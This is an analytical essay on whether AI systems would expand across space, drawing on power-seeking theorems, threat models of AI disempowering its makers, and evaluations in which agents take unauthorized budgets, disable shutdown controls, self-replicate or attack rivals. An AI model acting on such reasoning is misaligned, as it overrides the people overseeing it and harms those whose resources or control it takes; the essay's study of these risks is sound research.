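This objection is much weaker when applied to settling other star systems than to taking over Earth, because settling a lifeless system, unlike robbing a bank, might wrong nobody. An AI with all of Thorstad's scruples could refuse to take anything from humans and still want the rest of the Galaxy. Its main reasons to hold back would be the resources required, the delay and the danger, most of which the best-known formal results leave out.

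### What Turner and colleagues prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared in its published form in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn instrumental convergence into a theorem. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent is in one of them at a time. Each state carries a reward, R. The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step it has to wait, and it always follows the best available plan. The power of a state s is:

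Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting at s, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, because power is about future reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite even for a very patient agent.

The theorems are about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the claim as oppose it.

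Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and can never leave the one it enters. One room contains a single state, which usually represents shutdown in this model. The other contains three states, and the agent can move freely among them. Each of the four states has a different reward: 1, 2, 3 or 4. A sufficiently patient agent will enter the room containing the state worth 4 and settle in that state. The 4 is in the larger room in 18 of the 24 possible reward assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in three-quarters of them.

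Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. A similar result applies when two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way. If one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one. Both results hold at every discount factor. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers agents that do not discount at all. These agents' best plans tend to lead towards larger sets of cycles, which are loops of states that an agent can repeat forever.

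We can apply the same argument to space. If staying home leaves one long-run state available and leaving opens up 99 others, a patient agent whose rewards are shuffled among these states will leave in 99 cases out of 100. But this example assumes that leaving has no downside. The agent also ends up in the single best system and has no use for the other 98, so it has a reason to want many systems to choose from, but not to occupy them all.

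If each state instead describes the whole world, including everything the agent owns, then owning more stars makes more states reachable. Counting states in that case strongly favours expansion, provided the agent is as likely to care about the arrangement of matter around a distant star as about anything else.

The paper comes closest to a claim about expansion in its conjecture that, when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. It does not prove this, and its theorems include no resources that an agent could accumulate.

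### Objections to counting options

Thorstad shows how much the theorems depend on how we count states. He adds a region called Dreamland to the example with the rooms. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move between any number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other room, so the theorem favours going there.

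If counting states predicted an agent's behavior, perhaps we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much alike and treat Dreamland as one state. But then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

Counting options also gives an AI no more reason to settle the Galaxy than to retreat into a simulation, because a simulated universe could have as many states as the real one. And if lifeless star systems seem much alike to an AI, 100 billion of them may add very few options that it cares about.

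Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how it would act if those values were shuffled among outcomes. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. At best, the theorem shows that such an agent is unusual, and only if its makers could easily have given it a shuffled version of those values instead.

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. His formal work finds some tendency for superintelligent agents to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering humans might close options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also need not be biased towards making them as secure as possible.

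Gallow's point could favour waiting to expand into space. An agent that hasn't launched self-replicating probes can still launch them next century, but it may never be able to recall the ones it has sent. Waiting could also limit its options if rivals could take the stars first, so an agent that likes to keep its options open has some reason to do either.

### When an extra star gives an agent more power

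In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what he thinks is right about the idea that AI agents would seek power, without relying on a particular kind of reward. His agents maximize expected utility in decision trees with a finite number of final outcomes. A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability, and an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about.

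To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He then compares three ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

- If it offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
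- If it extends the other's range in every direction, a random agent is certain to choose it (with probability 1).
- If it offers more only after we relabel the outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, and possibly no more likely.

Suppose an AI could have a second star without giving anything up. It could always ignore the star, so it could still choose any probability distribution over outcomes that was available before, and it would gain some new ones. Most agents with randomly chosen preferences would take the star. If the extra energy improved the chances of any given outcome, nearly all of them would.

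However, material that goes into a probe is no longer available at home, so launching one removes some of the lotteries available to the AI and adds others. Tarsney proves that no instrumentally convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options like these. He thinks his results predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that already controlled a whole solar system would be close to that position, and it would give up almost nothing by launching a small probe.

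Agents will take risks for more power. Suppose an AI expects a utility of 0.6 if it stays at home and 0.7 if it gains a second star, but trying for the star might end in a disaster worth 0. It should try if the chance of disaster, p, satisfies 0.7(1 − p) > 0.6, or p below about 14%. An AI that is already 99.9999% sure of getting everything it wants at home should not accept a risk of more than one in a million.

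An agent with a modest goal may still want more resources to make success more certain, but it would gain very little from them and could lose a good deal.

### Which goals favour expansion

An agent's goal favours expansion across space if the agent always gains from more resources, discounts the future very little, and faces no threat from distant systems.

AIs with similar-sounding goals can differ on the first condition. An AI that values each additional computer equally gains 100 billion times as much from 100 billion star systems as from one. If each system instead gives an AI half of whatever satisfaction it still lacks, ten systems give it 99.9% of everything it wants, and the rest of the Galaxy can add only the remaining 0.1%.

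Patience matters because stars take a long time to pay off. Suppose that settling a star takes 200 years and then repays its cost 10,000 times over. With continuous discounting at a yearly rate r, the present value of the return after t years, as a multiple of the cost, is:

10,000 × e^(−rt)

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the star is worth about 1,350 times what the agent spends to get it. At 5%, it is worth about 0.45 times what the agent spends, so the agent does not expand.

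| Yearly discount rate | Value of a star reached in 200 years | Longest wait that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,800 times the cost | 92,000 years |
| 0.1% | 8,190 times the cost | 9,200 years |
| 1% | 1,350 times the cost | 920 years |
| 4.6% | About the cost | 200 years |
| 5% | 0.45 times the cost | 184 years |

If the agent needs the proceeds shipped back at the same speed, it must wait 400 years, and at a 1% discount rate the return falls to about 180 times the cost. Goals that an AI can pursue where the proceeds are, such as running computations, therefore favour expansion more than goals that require the proceeds to be shipped back.

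The example also shows that knowing γ is close to 1 is not enough to tell whether an agent wants the star. With steps of one year, a 1% discount rate gives a γ of 0.990, and a 5% rate gives 0.951. Both look close to 1, but over 200 steps the difference grows so large that only the agent with the 1% rate wants the star.

An impatient AI might still spread by short hops. Suppose a mission to Proxima Centauri, 42 years away at a tenth of light speed, yielded 10,000 times the resources spent on it when it arrived. Discounted at 5% a year, that return would still be worth about 1,200 times the resources spent. The colony there would then make the same decision about the next star if its goals and discount rate had not changed. Discounting therefore limits the length of each hop more than the total distance a lineage can cover. A direct flight to Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years,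 so the same 10,000-fold return would justify it only for agents that discount by less than 0.0004% a year.

The risk that a colony will attack its founder can outweigh even a large return. A colony 20 light-years away may change its goals, and its founder will not find out for 20 years. Suppose everything the founder has at home is worth a billion probes. At a 1% discount rate, the star's expected return is worth about 1,350 probes. The founder does better not to launch if there is more than about a one-in-a-million chance that the colony will eventually return and destroy the founder's home.

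### Would a rational AI see any point?

In a May 2026 article, Popov expected rational AI to reject prestige and romance as reasons to expand. Ivliev replied that rationality depends on goals. His practical reasons to expand include storing genomes and embryos, running backup computers on another star's energy, and setting up small outposts whose uses nobody can yet predict.

He puts the case for backups as a simple inequality:

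pV > c

V is the long-term value a civilization places on surviving, p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end it if it stayed in one place, and c is the cost of sending backups. Because small probes cost so little, Ivliev thinks almost any risk justifies them.

This seems right for harmless archives, but the inequality leaves out the possibility that the backups themselves cause the disaster. If the chance of that is q, the condition becomes pV > c + qV. When c is tiny, this reduces almost to p > q, so a low c is not enough to justify sending probes, and a rational AI should send backups only if they prevent more disasters than they cause. Ivliev proposes limiting replication or sending probes that cannot replicate, which keeps q low but also limits how far the expansion goes.

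An AI would also need relatively few backups. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of destruction in some period. The chance of losing everything falls to one in 10,000 with two sites and to one in ten billion with five. Some disasters could hit several neighbouring sites at once, so a careful AI might want a few dozen, spread widely, but it would hardly need 100 billion. Ivliev's motives therefore give an AI good reason to expand quietly, as he predicts, but only weak reason to fill a galaxy.

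Advanced civilizations might instead devote all their resources to efficient local computing. Ivliev answers that even they would want to protect their computers, unless they always valued more computing above any reduction in risk. Popov's argument also gives an AI no reason to stay home if it has an open-ended goal and little fear of its own colonies.

### How widely would misaligned goals vary?

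The theorems about random goals matter more if misaligned AI has goals close to random. On one account, selection narrows a civilization's values before its first launch, but a misaligned AI partly undoes this because its goals need not resemble those of the species that built it.

If so, misaligned AIs would vary more in their goals than their makers did, which would give selection for expansion more variation to act on. Instrumental convergence would then apply in an unusual way, because the AIs would share little except their reasons to acquire resources.

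Thorstad doubts that capable AI would have such strange goals. He discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks training on nearly all areas of human knowledge makes mistakes like this less likely, much as broader experience does in people, and current language models can easily explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

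The example also suggests that misaligned goals may be far from random, since the agent pursued the wrong part of its task, collecting keys, rather than something unrelated to it. If misaligned AI usually ends up with a distorted version of its training task, whether it expands into space will depend on whether that version has a natural end. An AI that collects keys would have no obvious point at which to stop, unlike one that finishes a list of assigned jobs.

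Some alignment researchers are much more pessimistic. One expects humans to share more values with aliens than with misaligned AI, because similar evolutionary processes shaped both humans and aliens. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to turn its part of the universe into something simple and repetitive, such as tiny molecular shapes. His wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves this way. He also hopes that humans with aligned AI will settle the stars and fill them with many kinds of minds. In his view, both aligned and misaligned AI would expand, but they would use the territory differently.

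### Four kinds of AI

The three conditions can apply to both aligned and misaligned AI, because either kind may have goals that more stars would help it achieve. The entries below are inferences from those conditions, since nobody has observed any of these cases.

| Kind of AI | Drive to expand | Likely delay | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, with an open-ended goal | Strong | Short once it is secure at home | High, unless it saves its resources for later |
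| Misaligned, with a goal it can satisfy locally | Weak and mostly defensive | Indefinite, unless it sees a threat | Low beyond its own system |
| Aligned, with principals who favour expansion | About as strong as theirs | As long as they need to plan and agree | High if they want to build on a large scale |
| Aligned, with cautious principals | Weak or conditional | Long, possibly permanent | Low, perhaps a few probes and archives |

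A *misaligned AI with an open-ended goal* has the clearest reason to expand across space. If its goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, every star can power more computers. It also needn't consult anyone before leaving. Still, it might wait for growth at home to slow, as Hanson's colonists do, and it would have to be patient enough to wait for the first trip to yield a benefit.

Space can also make misalignment more dangerous, because values that are harmless on one planet can be disastrous at the scale of a galaxy. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for goals that an agent values so highly that a feasible amount of success outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Suppose an AI values each settled star system at 1 and counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1 million. It would not disempower humans to gain one system, but it would do so to gain 100 billion if they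 stood in its way. If humans did not stand in its way, it could settle those systems without disempowering humanity.

A *misaligned AI with a local goal* might want only to keep a number in its own memory as high as possible. Once the number reaches its maximum, controlling more stars can't raise it, but could still help protect it by letting the AI detect attacks earlier or giving it a backup location. On Tarsney's account, even a small gain in certainty is worth something, so this AI might put sensors or defences around its neighbourhood. It would stop when further defences added more danger than they removed.

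An aligned AI whose principals favour expansion could end up with as much territory as a misaligned AI calculating pi. Instrumental convergence applies to people too, because anyone who wants as many happy lives or as much knowledge as possible can use more stars. One participant in an online discussion of the Grabby Values Selection Thesis thought the people now competing for control of advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically. He added that this could reverse if governments took over the projects.

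The principals would probably take longer to start expanding, because they would have to agree on a plan and might want to be sure it will not cause suffering. They might also leave some star systems untouched as nature reserves, which would make their territory harder to see.

An *aligned AI with cautious principals* is the most likely to hold back, since its principals can refuse expansion even when it would serve their other goals. But caution can also be a reason to expand. The researcher with the pessimistic view of misaligned AI also considered a humanity that never builds superintelligence. He gave it a 50% chance of losing its part of the universe to evolved aliens, a 30% chance of losing it to misaligned AI that aliens had built, and a 20% chance of keeping it. These are rough guesses, but principals who believed them might ask their AI to claim nearby star systems early, even without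 plans to use those systems.

### Could an AI destroy its makers and then stay home?

Rees and Livio described quiet electronic minds in Scientific American. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton, an Earth scientist, objects that this picture is hard to square with AI also being the reason we see no biological aliens. The AI would have to be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers and then lose all interest in expansion, which Walton finds contrived. He thinks it more likely that such events destroy the machines as well as their makers, or that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far.

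A single agent that discounts future returns could behave this way. Suppose an AI discounts at 5% a year, and removing the people who could switch it off would return 100 times the resources used within five years. The present value of that return is about 78 times the resources used, so the AI attacks. If the return from a star takes 200 years to arrive, its present value is only 0.45 times the resources needed to get it, so the AI doesn't expand into space afterwards. An AI with a local goal could behave the same way without discounting, because its makers, unlike distant stars, can interfere with its goal.

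Walton also argues that an expanding AI could not avoid natural selection. Messages between its distant parts would take years or centuries, so the parts would gradually accumulate different information. They would also have to adapt to local materials and energy sources to copy themselves. As differences built up, some copies would spread better than others, producing a branching tree of machine life. He concludes that an AI determined not to evolve could not expand at all.

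Keeping one's present goals is one of the standard convergent goals, so if expansion does make goals change, an AI may prefer to stay in one place. It might kill its makers because they could alter its goals, then stay home because its colonies might alter them too, which is the behavior Walton finds implausible. But Walton probably overstates how inevitable the change is, since copies of an AI can learn different facts about their surroundings and still want the same things.

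The comments on Walton's essay were mostly about whether AI would be able to expand. One reader suggested that space might be too hostile even for AI to colonize. Walton answered that machines are already leaving the Solar System, and that an AI able to exterminate humanity could surely reach the Moon. The reader then suggested that an AI might be clever enough to destroy its makers but still make fatal mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Walton replied, much as Hart had, that such an explanation has to hold every time.

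That last point is his strongest. An AI could coherently kill its makers and stay home, and many may do so, but this explains an empty galaxy only if every AI that kills its makers is impatient, easily satisfied or afraid of its own colonies.

### When many AIs compete

Whether a civilization controlled by one AI expands depends on that AI's motives, but among thousands of AIs, the most patient may matter far more than the average. Suppose 1,000 AIs share a solar system and each has one unit of resources. Any of them could reach a nearby star using half a unit and get 5,000 units in return 200 years later. All but one discount future resources at 5% a year, so they ignore the star. The remaining AI discounts at 1% and goes ahead. If the others have kept their single units, it owns about 83% of all the resources after 200 years.

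The example assumes that the other 999 let this happen. They might block the launch, demand a share of the proceeds or send probes of their own. An AI with no use for a star may still want to keep it from a rival that could use it to build weapons, so competition can also push reluctant AIs to expand.

Danger can discourage or encourage expansion, depending on where it is. If rivals would follow the patient AI and give its colony a 4% chance of destruction each year, the risk effectively raises the AI's discount rate from 1% to 5%, and the star is no longer worth settling. If the danger is only at home, the AI has even more reason to leave.

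## What tests of existing AI systems show

No one has tested whether an AI system would choose to settle other stars. Researchers have tested some *language models* and *agents* for behaviour that could contribute to expansion, such as taking more resources than a job needs, copying themselves or attacking a rival. Language models learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Agents are language models with tools that let them act, for example by running commands on a computer.

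### Taking more than a task needs

InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 written scenarios in which a model could propose the kinds of plans instrumental convergence predicts. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second model judges whether each answer contains such reasoning.

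Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these scenarios to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, at 16 points in the later stages of its training. At the first point, 25% of its answers counted as instrumental. The share rose to 46%, then fell to 12% in the finished model. For most of this period, its trainers rewarded it for correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. This training encouraged power-seeking only at first, although one might expect it to keep doing so.

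These percentages are unreliable. Two judge models agreed on only 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% when the score was highest, which is little better than chance. A high score also shows only that the model wrote such a plan in response to a scenario that invited one.

AI agents doing ordinary work rarely seek power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, control of an isolated Linux computer and a total of 2,800 routine tasks. An action counted as power-seeking if it gained resources or access, or protected the agent, beyond what the task needed. A judge model flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6%. The average score for unneeded resource acquisition was 0.87% before correction. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge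 flagged every run, so it can at least detect blatant cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, often starting on later tasks in its queue before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, since the model was inventing instructions and then following them. Threatening agents with termination did not increase power-seeking, which occurred at a rate of 1% with the threat alone and 2% in the baseline condition. But each run lasted only ten tasks, with at most 25 turns per task, which Azarm and colleagues say may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge.

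The low rates also depend on which behavior is counted. Azarm and colleagues told their judges to ignore unneeded administrator rights if using them was standard practice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) counts choices of this kind and finds that agents built on a wide range of mainstream models use more powerful tools than they need. *FORTIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern under ordinary working conditions. One cause it identifies is that a model asked to change several things picks a tool that covers all of them instead of using a narrower tool several times. A model that does this takes excess power, but mostly for convenience.

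The best evidence on why agents overstep comes from Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The agents used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it. The conditions made a large difference:

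| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
| Permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

The tested agents almost never used the shortcut when it did nothing for the task. Agents that valued budgets or their own survival as final goals would have had some reason to use it anyway, so this fits the idea that the tested agents used it as a means. In one task, a cloud service was 500 credits short and the official remedy was blocked. GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. An agent that wanted as many credits as possible would have had no reason to stop at 500. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users, though they caution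 that behaviour in short tasks does not reveal a model's underlying goals.

AI agents also exceeded their authorized scope in several incidents in 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff at Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

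Tests of copying are more directly relevant to self-replicating probes. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) covers more than 20 agents in settings modelled on real deployments and reports widespread risks of uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. If the workload prompts the copying, though, the agent has no reason to continue once the work is done. A lineage of probes would have to keep copying itself for thousands of years with nobody assigning it more work.

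### Agents in simulated worlds

Simulated societies resemble space expansion more closely, but their results are easier to misread. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play alien civilizations with pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlooks. Xue and colleagues had programmed the militarists to attack weaker civilizations, and the militarists set out to annihilate weaker neighbours. They took this as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing our location, but the result only reflects how they had programmed the militarists.

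One militarist civilization was called Three-Body, and it cited the dangers of a "dark forest universe" to justify its military buildup. Both terms come from novels by Liu Cixin in which civilizations hide from one another and destroy any they find. The phrase may have come from the prompt or from the model's training, but in either case the model was reproducing a familiar story.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did not give their agents an outlook or tell them to survive. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid, used energy at every step and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Where food was plentiful, the number of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, while others built up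 a reserve first. The reproduction experiment used only this model because a growing population made the others too expensive to run.

The researchers then put pairs of agents in a world with no food and very little energy left. In a separate experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly poison zone.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was in a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
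|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models absorb survival instincts from human writing. But if models had a single survival instinct, it should have shown up in both experiments.

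Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy, but it mostly refused to cross the poison.

The samples also seem to be very small. The reported percentages and spreads are consistent with six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83.3% would mean that it attacked in five of six trials. The rate fell to one in six when GPT-4o was told that it was a player in a simulation game. Even if telling it this had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

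The prompt lists reproducing and killing among the available actions and shows each agent its parent, descendants and remaining energy, which makes a biological story easy to recognize. A model trained on many accounts of animals and people competing for food could continue that story without wanting anything. GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-4o, never attacked, so results for one model may not reliably predict how its successors behave.

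Another version of this world, with two rich patches of food, came closest to testing expansion. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its cap of 60. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put. The two models spread differently, but exploring a small grid does not show that an agent wants to own it.

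Other simulations add inheritance, which selection within a civilization would require. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can use energy to produce offspring that inherit their personality traits with mutations. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), offspring blend the attributes of two parents, and the simulation relies by design on the strategic knowledge in the model's training text. Such simulations could show which traits spread, but not how faithfully real machines would pass on their values, because the researchers choose the mutation rules.

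### What competition does to a model

Competition can also change a model directly, through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the winning versions. In the method shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with the original.

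| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

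Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest increase, 189%, was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, but it amounts to only about three percentage points. Llama's rate on the same task fell while its posts became slightly more popular, so winning does not always require more dishonesty. The gains in persuasion extended from simulated readers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

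This is decent evidence that competition can wear away a value that nobody meant to remove, but weaker evidence about a race across space. The Eudaimonians would copy their rivals' methods while protecting their own goals, whereas these models had no chance to protect theirs because the training altered them directly. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with the originals and with each other. A comparison group trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from selecting winning messages and how much from the extra training.

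*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes agents that earn money by answering arithmetic problems, with new agents replacing those that go bankrupt. As a control, a neutral version keeps variation and inheritance but removes the incentives, so any trend that remains comes from biased mutation. The agents also cannot plan against one another, so the experiment separates blind selection from strategy.

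Agents that can influence one another may respond to competition without any retraining. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's limited budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. The agents advise one another on what to do, and in the competitive version they sometimes gave self-serving advice. This is a change of tactics under pressure, and it might disappear as soon as the pressure is removed.

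### What a better test would measure

To predict expansion, researchers would need to know how much an AI values distant rewards, whether it ever has enough, and what it would give up to leave resources alone.

Patience is probably the easiest of these to measure, because an agent's discount rate can be calculated from the longest wait it accepts for a given return. Researchers could find that wait for a model, then repeat the choice with different rewards and different wording. If the model accepts 900 years in one version and ten in another, it has no stable discount rate on which to base predictions. Researchers could check the effect of wording with the method in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which adds a short passage encouraging or forbidding instrumental behaviour to each InstrumentalEval scenario and compares the scores.

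The preference would also have to last. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals can shift gradually over a long run while its behaviour changes only subtly. Tests should therefore give a model the same choice before and after months of unrelated work. Waiting should also require a real sacrifice, since a model loses nothing by waiting 200 imaginary years. For example, it could give up computing time it needs today for a larger allowance next month.

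To test whether an agent takes more when more is available, researchers could rerun the budget task with 500, 5 million and 500 billion credits within reach. An agent that always takes 500 has a need it can satisfy, but one that takes more as the supply grows may not. Researchers could compare the results with those from an open-ended task, such as calculating digits of pi, where more computing power always helps.

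GPT-5.5 showed restraint on a small scale, and left its task unfinished as a result. A stronger test would increase the loss in steps, so that an agent that left resources alone would lose 1%, then 10%, then all of its results. It would also include a rival that took whatever the agent left. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) has part of this design, with several agents competing over shared computer systems. Each agent is responsible for some of the resources but is technically able to interfere with the others'. An agent that held back there, even as a rival gained from its restraint, would be in much the same position as Hart's Vegans when their neighbours began travelling to other stars.

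## Whether restraint or stable values could make expansion optional

Hart's Vegans can refuse to expand, but a neighbour that does expand will take the stars they leave. Groups within one civilization face the same problem with each other. Three outcomes would turn expansion from a race into a choice:

- *Nobody expands.* Everyone able to leave stays home, and keeps staying home.
- *Expansion under fixed values.* A civilization spreads, but every colony keeps the founders' values, so competition between colonies has nothing to select.
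- *Expansion under agreed limits.* Colonies may hold different values and change them, but enforceable rules stop them from racing, fighting or burning whatever they pass.

Space would remain unsettled only if everyone decided to stay home. A civilization with fixed values or agreed limits could still fill its galaxy, but it would have decided for itself what to do there.

### Assadi's three conditions

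Competition has changed how people live without anyone deciding that it should. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased and most people would probably not have chosen the change.

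Assadi calls a repetition of this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Expansion would not be an example if nearly everyone wanted to fill the Galaxy, because they would be choosing it.

Any of three conditions could, in principle, stop the pressure:

- A *world government* could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
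- Through *strong multilateral coordination*, states or other groups could hold each other to such limits without a government above them.
- A *strong defensive advantage* would let a group ignore its competitors, because they could not take what it has.

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three are missing. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

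P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. If each is 50%, the bound is 12.5%, and getting the bound below 1% requires being about 78% sure of each condition. The true probability could be higher, because a condition can hold for a while and then lapse. A world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

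All three conditions work differently between stars, and one of them partly undermines another.

### Governing across light-years

*What is lock-in?* explains Nick Bostrom's term *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be one, and so would an AI that could prevent any challenge to its control.

Distance makes a singleton harder to maintain. Torres (2018), writing in Nautilus, gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a planet 20.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would need about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth. Torres compares a government with such delays to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery.

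The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this lumps very different distances together. Delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial. Delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if the rulers live much longer than we do. Only delays of millennia or more have the consequences that Torres describes. This seems right about sending orders, but ancient empires also lost provinces, and a colony moving away at half the speed of light would be harder to recover.

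A government that anticipates this might forbid anyone to leave. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government within a few centuries, which would manage economic competition, overpopulation and value drift. Independent colonies could undo that management, so the government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit. But if a single group escapes and keeps expanding, it makes little difference how many others the government stopped.

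Suppose the ban works so well that the chance of an unauthorized departure is only one in a million each year. The chance of no departure in T years is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^T ≈ e^(−T/1,000,000)

A government with a one-in-a-million chance each year of failing to stop expansion has a 37% chance of stopping it for a million years. If there are ten independent centres, each with the same yearly chance of failure, the chance that none fails in that time is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so even a government this effective would probably not stop expansion for long by astronomical standards. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of North Korea, which has extremely strict limits on emigration but which, by the reader's account, thousands of people still escape every year.

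The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of a departure never falls. If it halved every 100,000 years because the authorities kept improving their methods, the expected number of departures over all future time would be only about 0.14, and the chance that nobody ever left would be about 87%. Probability alone therefore doesn't rule out a permanent ban, but the ban would have to become steadily more reliable for as long as the danger is large.

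### Catching an escapee

The authorities could also try to catch whoever leaves. In the 2008 chapter on the hardscrapple frontier, Hanson argues that this is feasible only during a crucial era, which begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, richer and more advanced forces can leave later and overrun the deviants. As growth and innovation slow, this advantage disappears. Long-range weapons are a poor substitute because a distant target can dodge them by moving unpredictably.

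The numbers bear this out. If an escapee travels at speed u and a pursuer leaves D years later at a higher speed w, the pursuer catches up after:

t = Du/(w − u)

An escapee that leaves at 0.5c is 50 light-years away after a century. A pursuer that then sets out at 0.6c gains a tenth of a light-year each year, so it catches the escapee after 500 years, 300 light-years from home.

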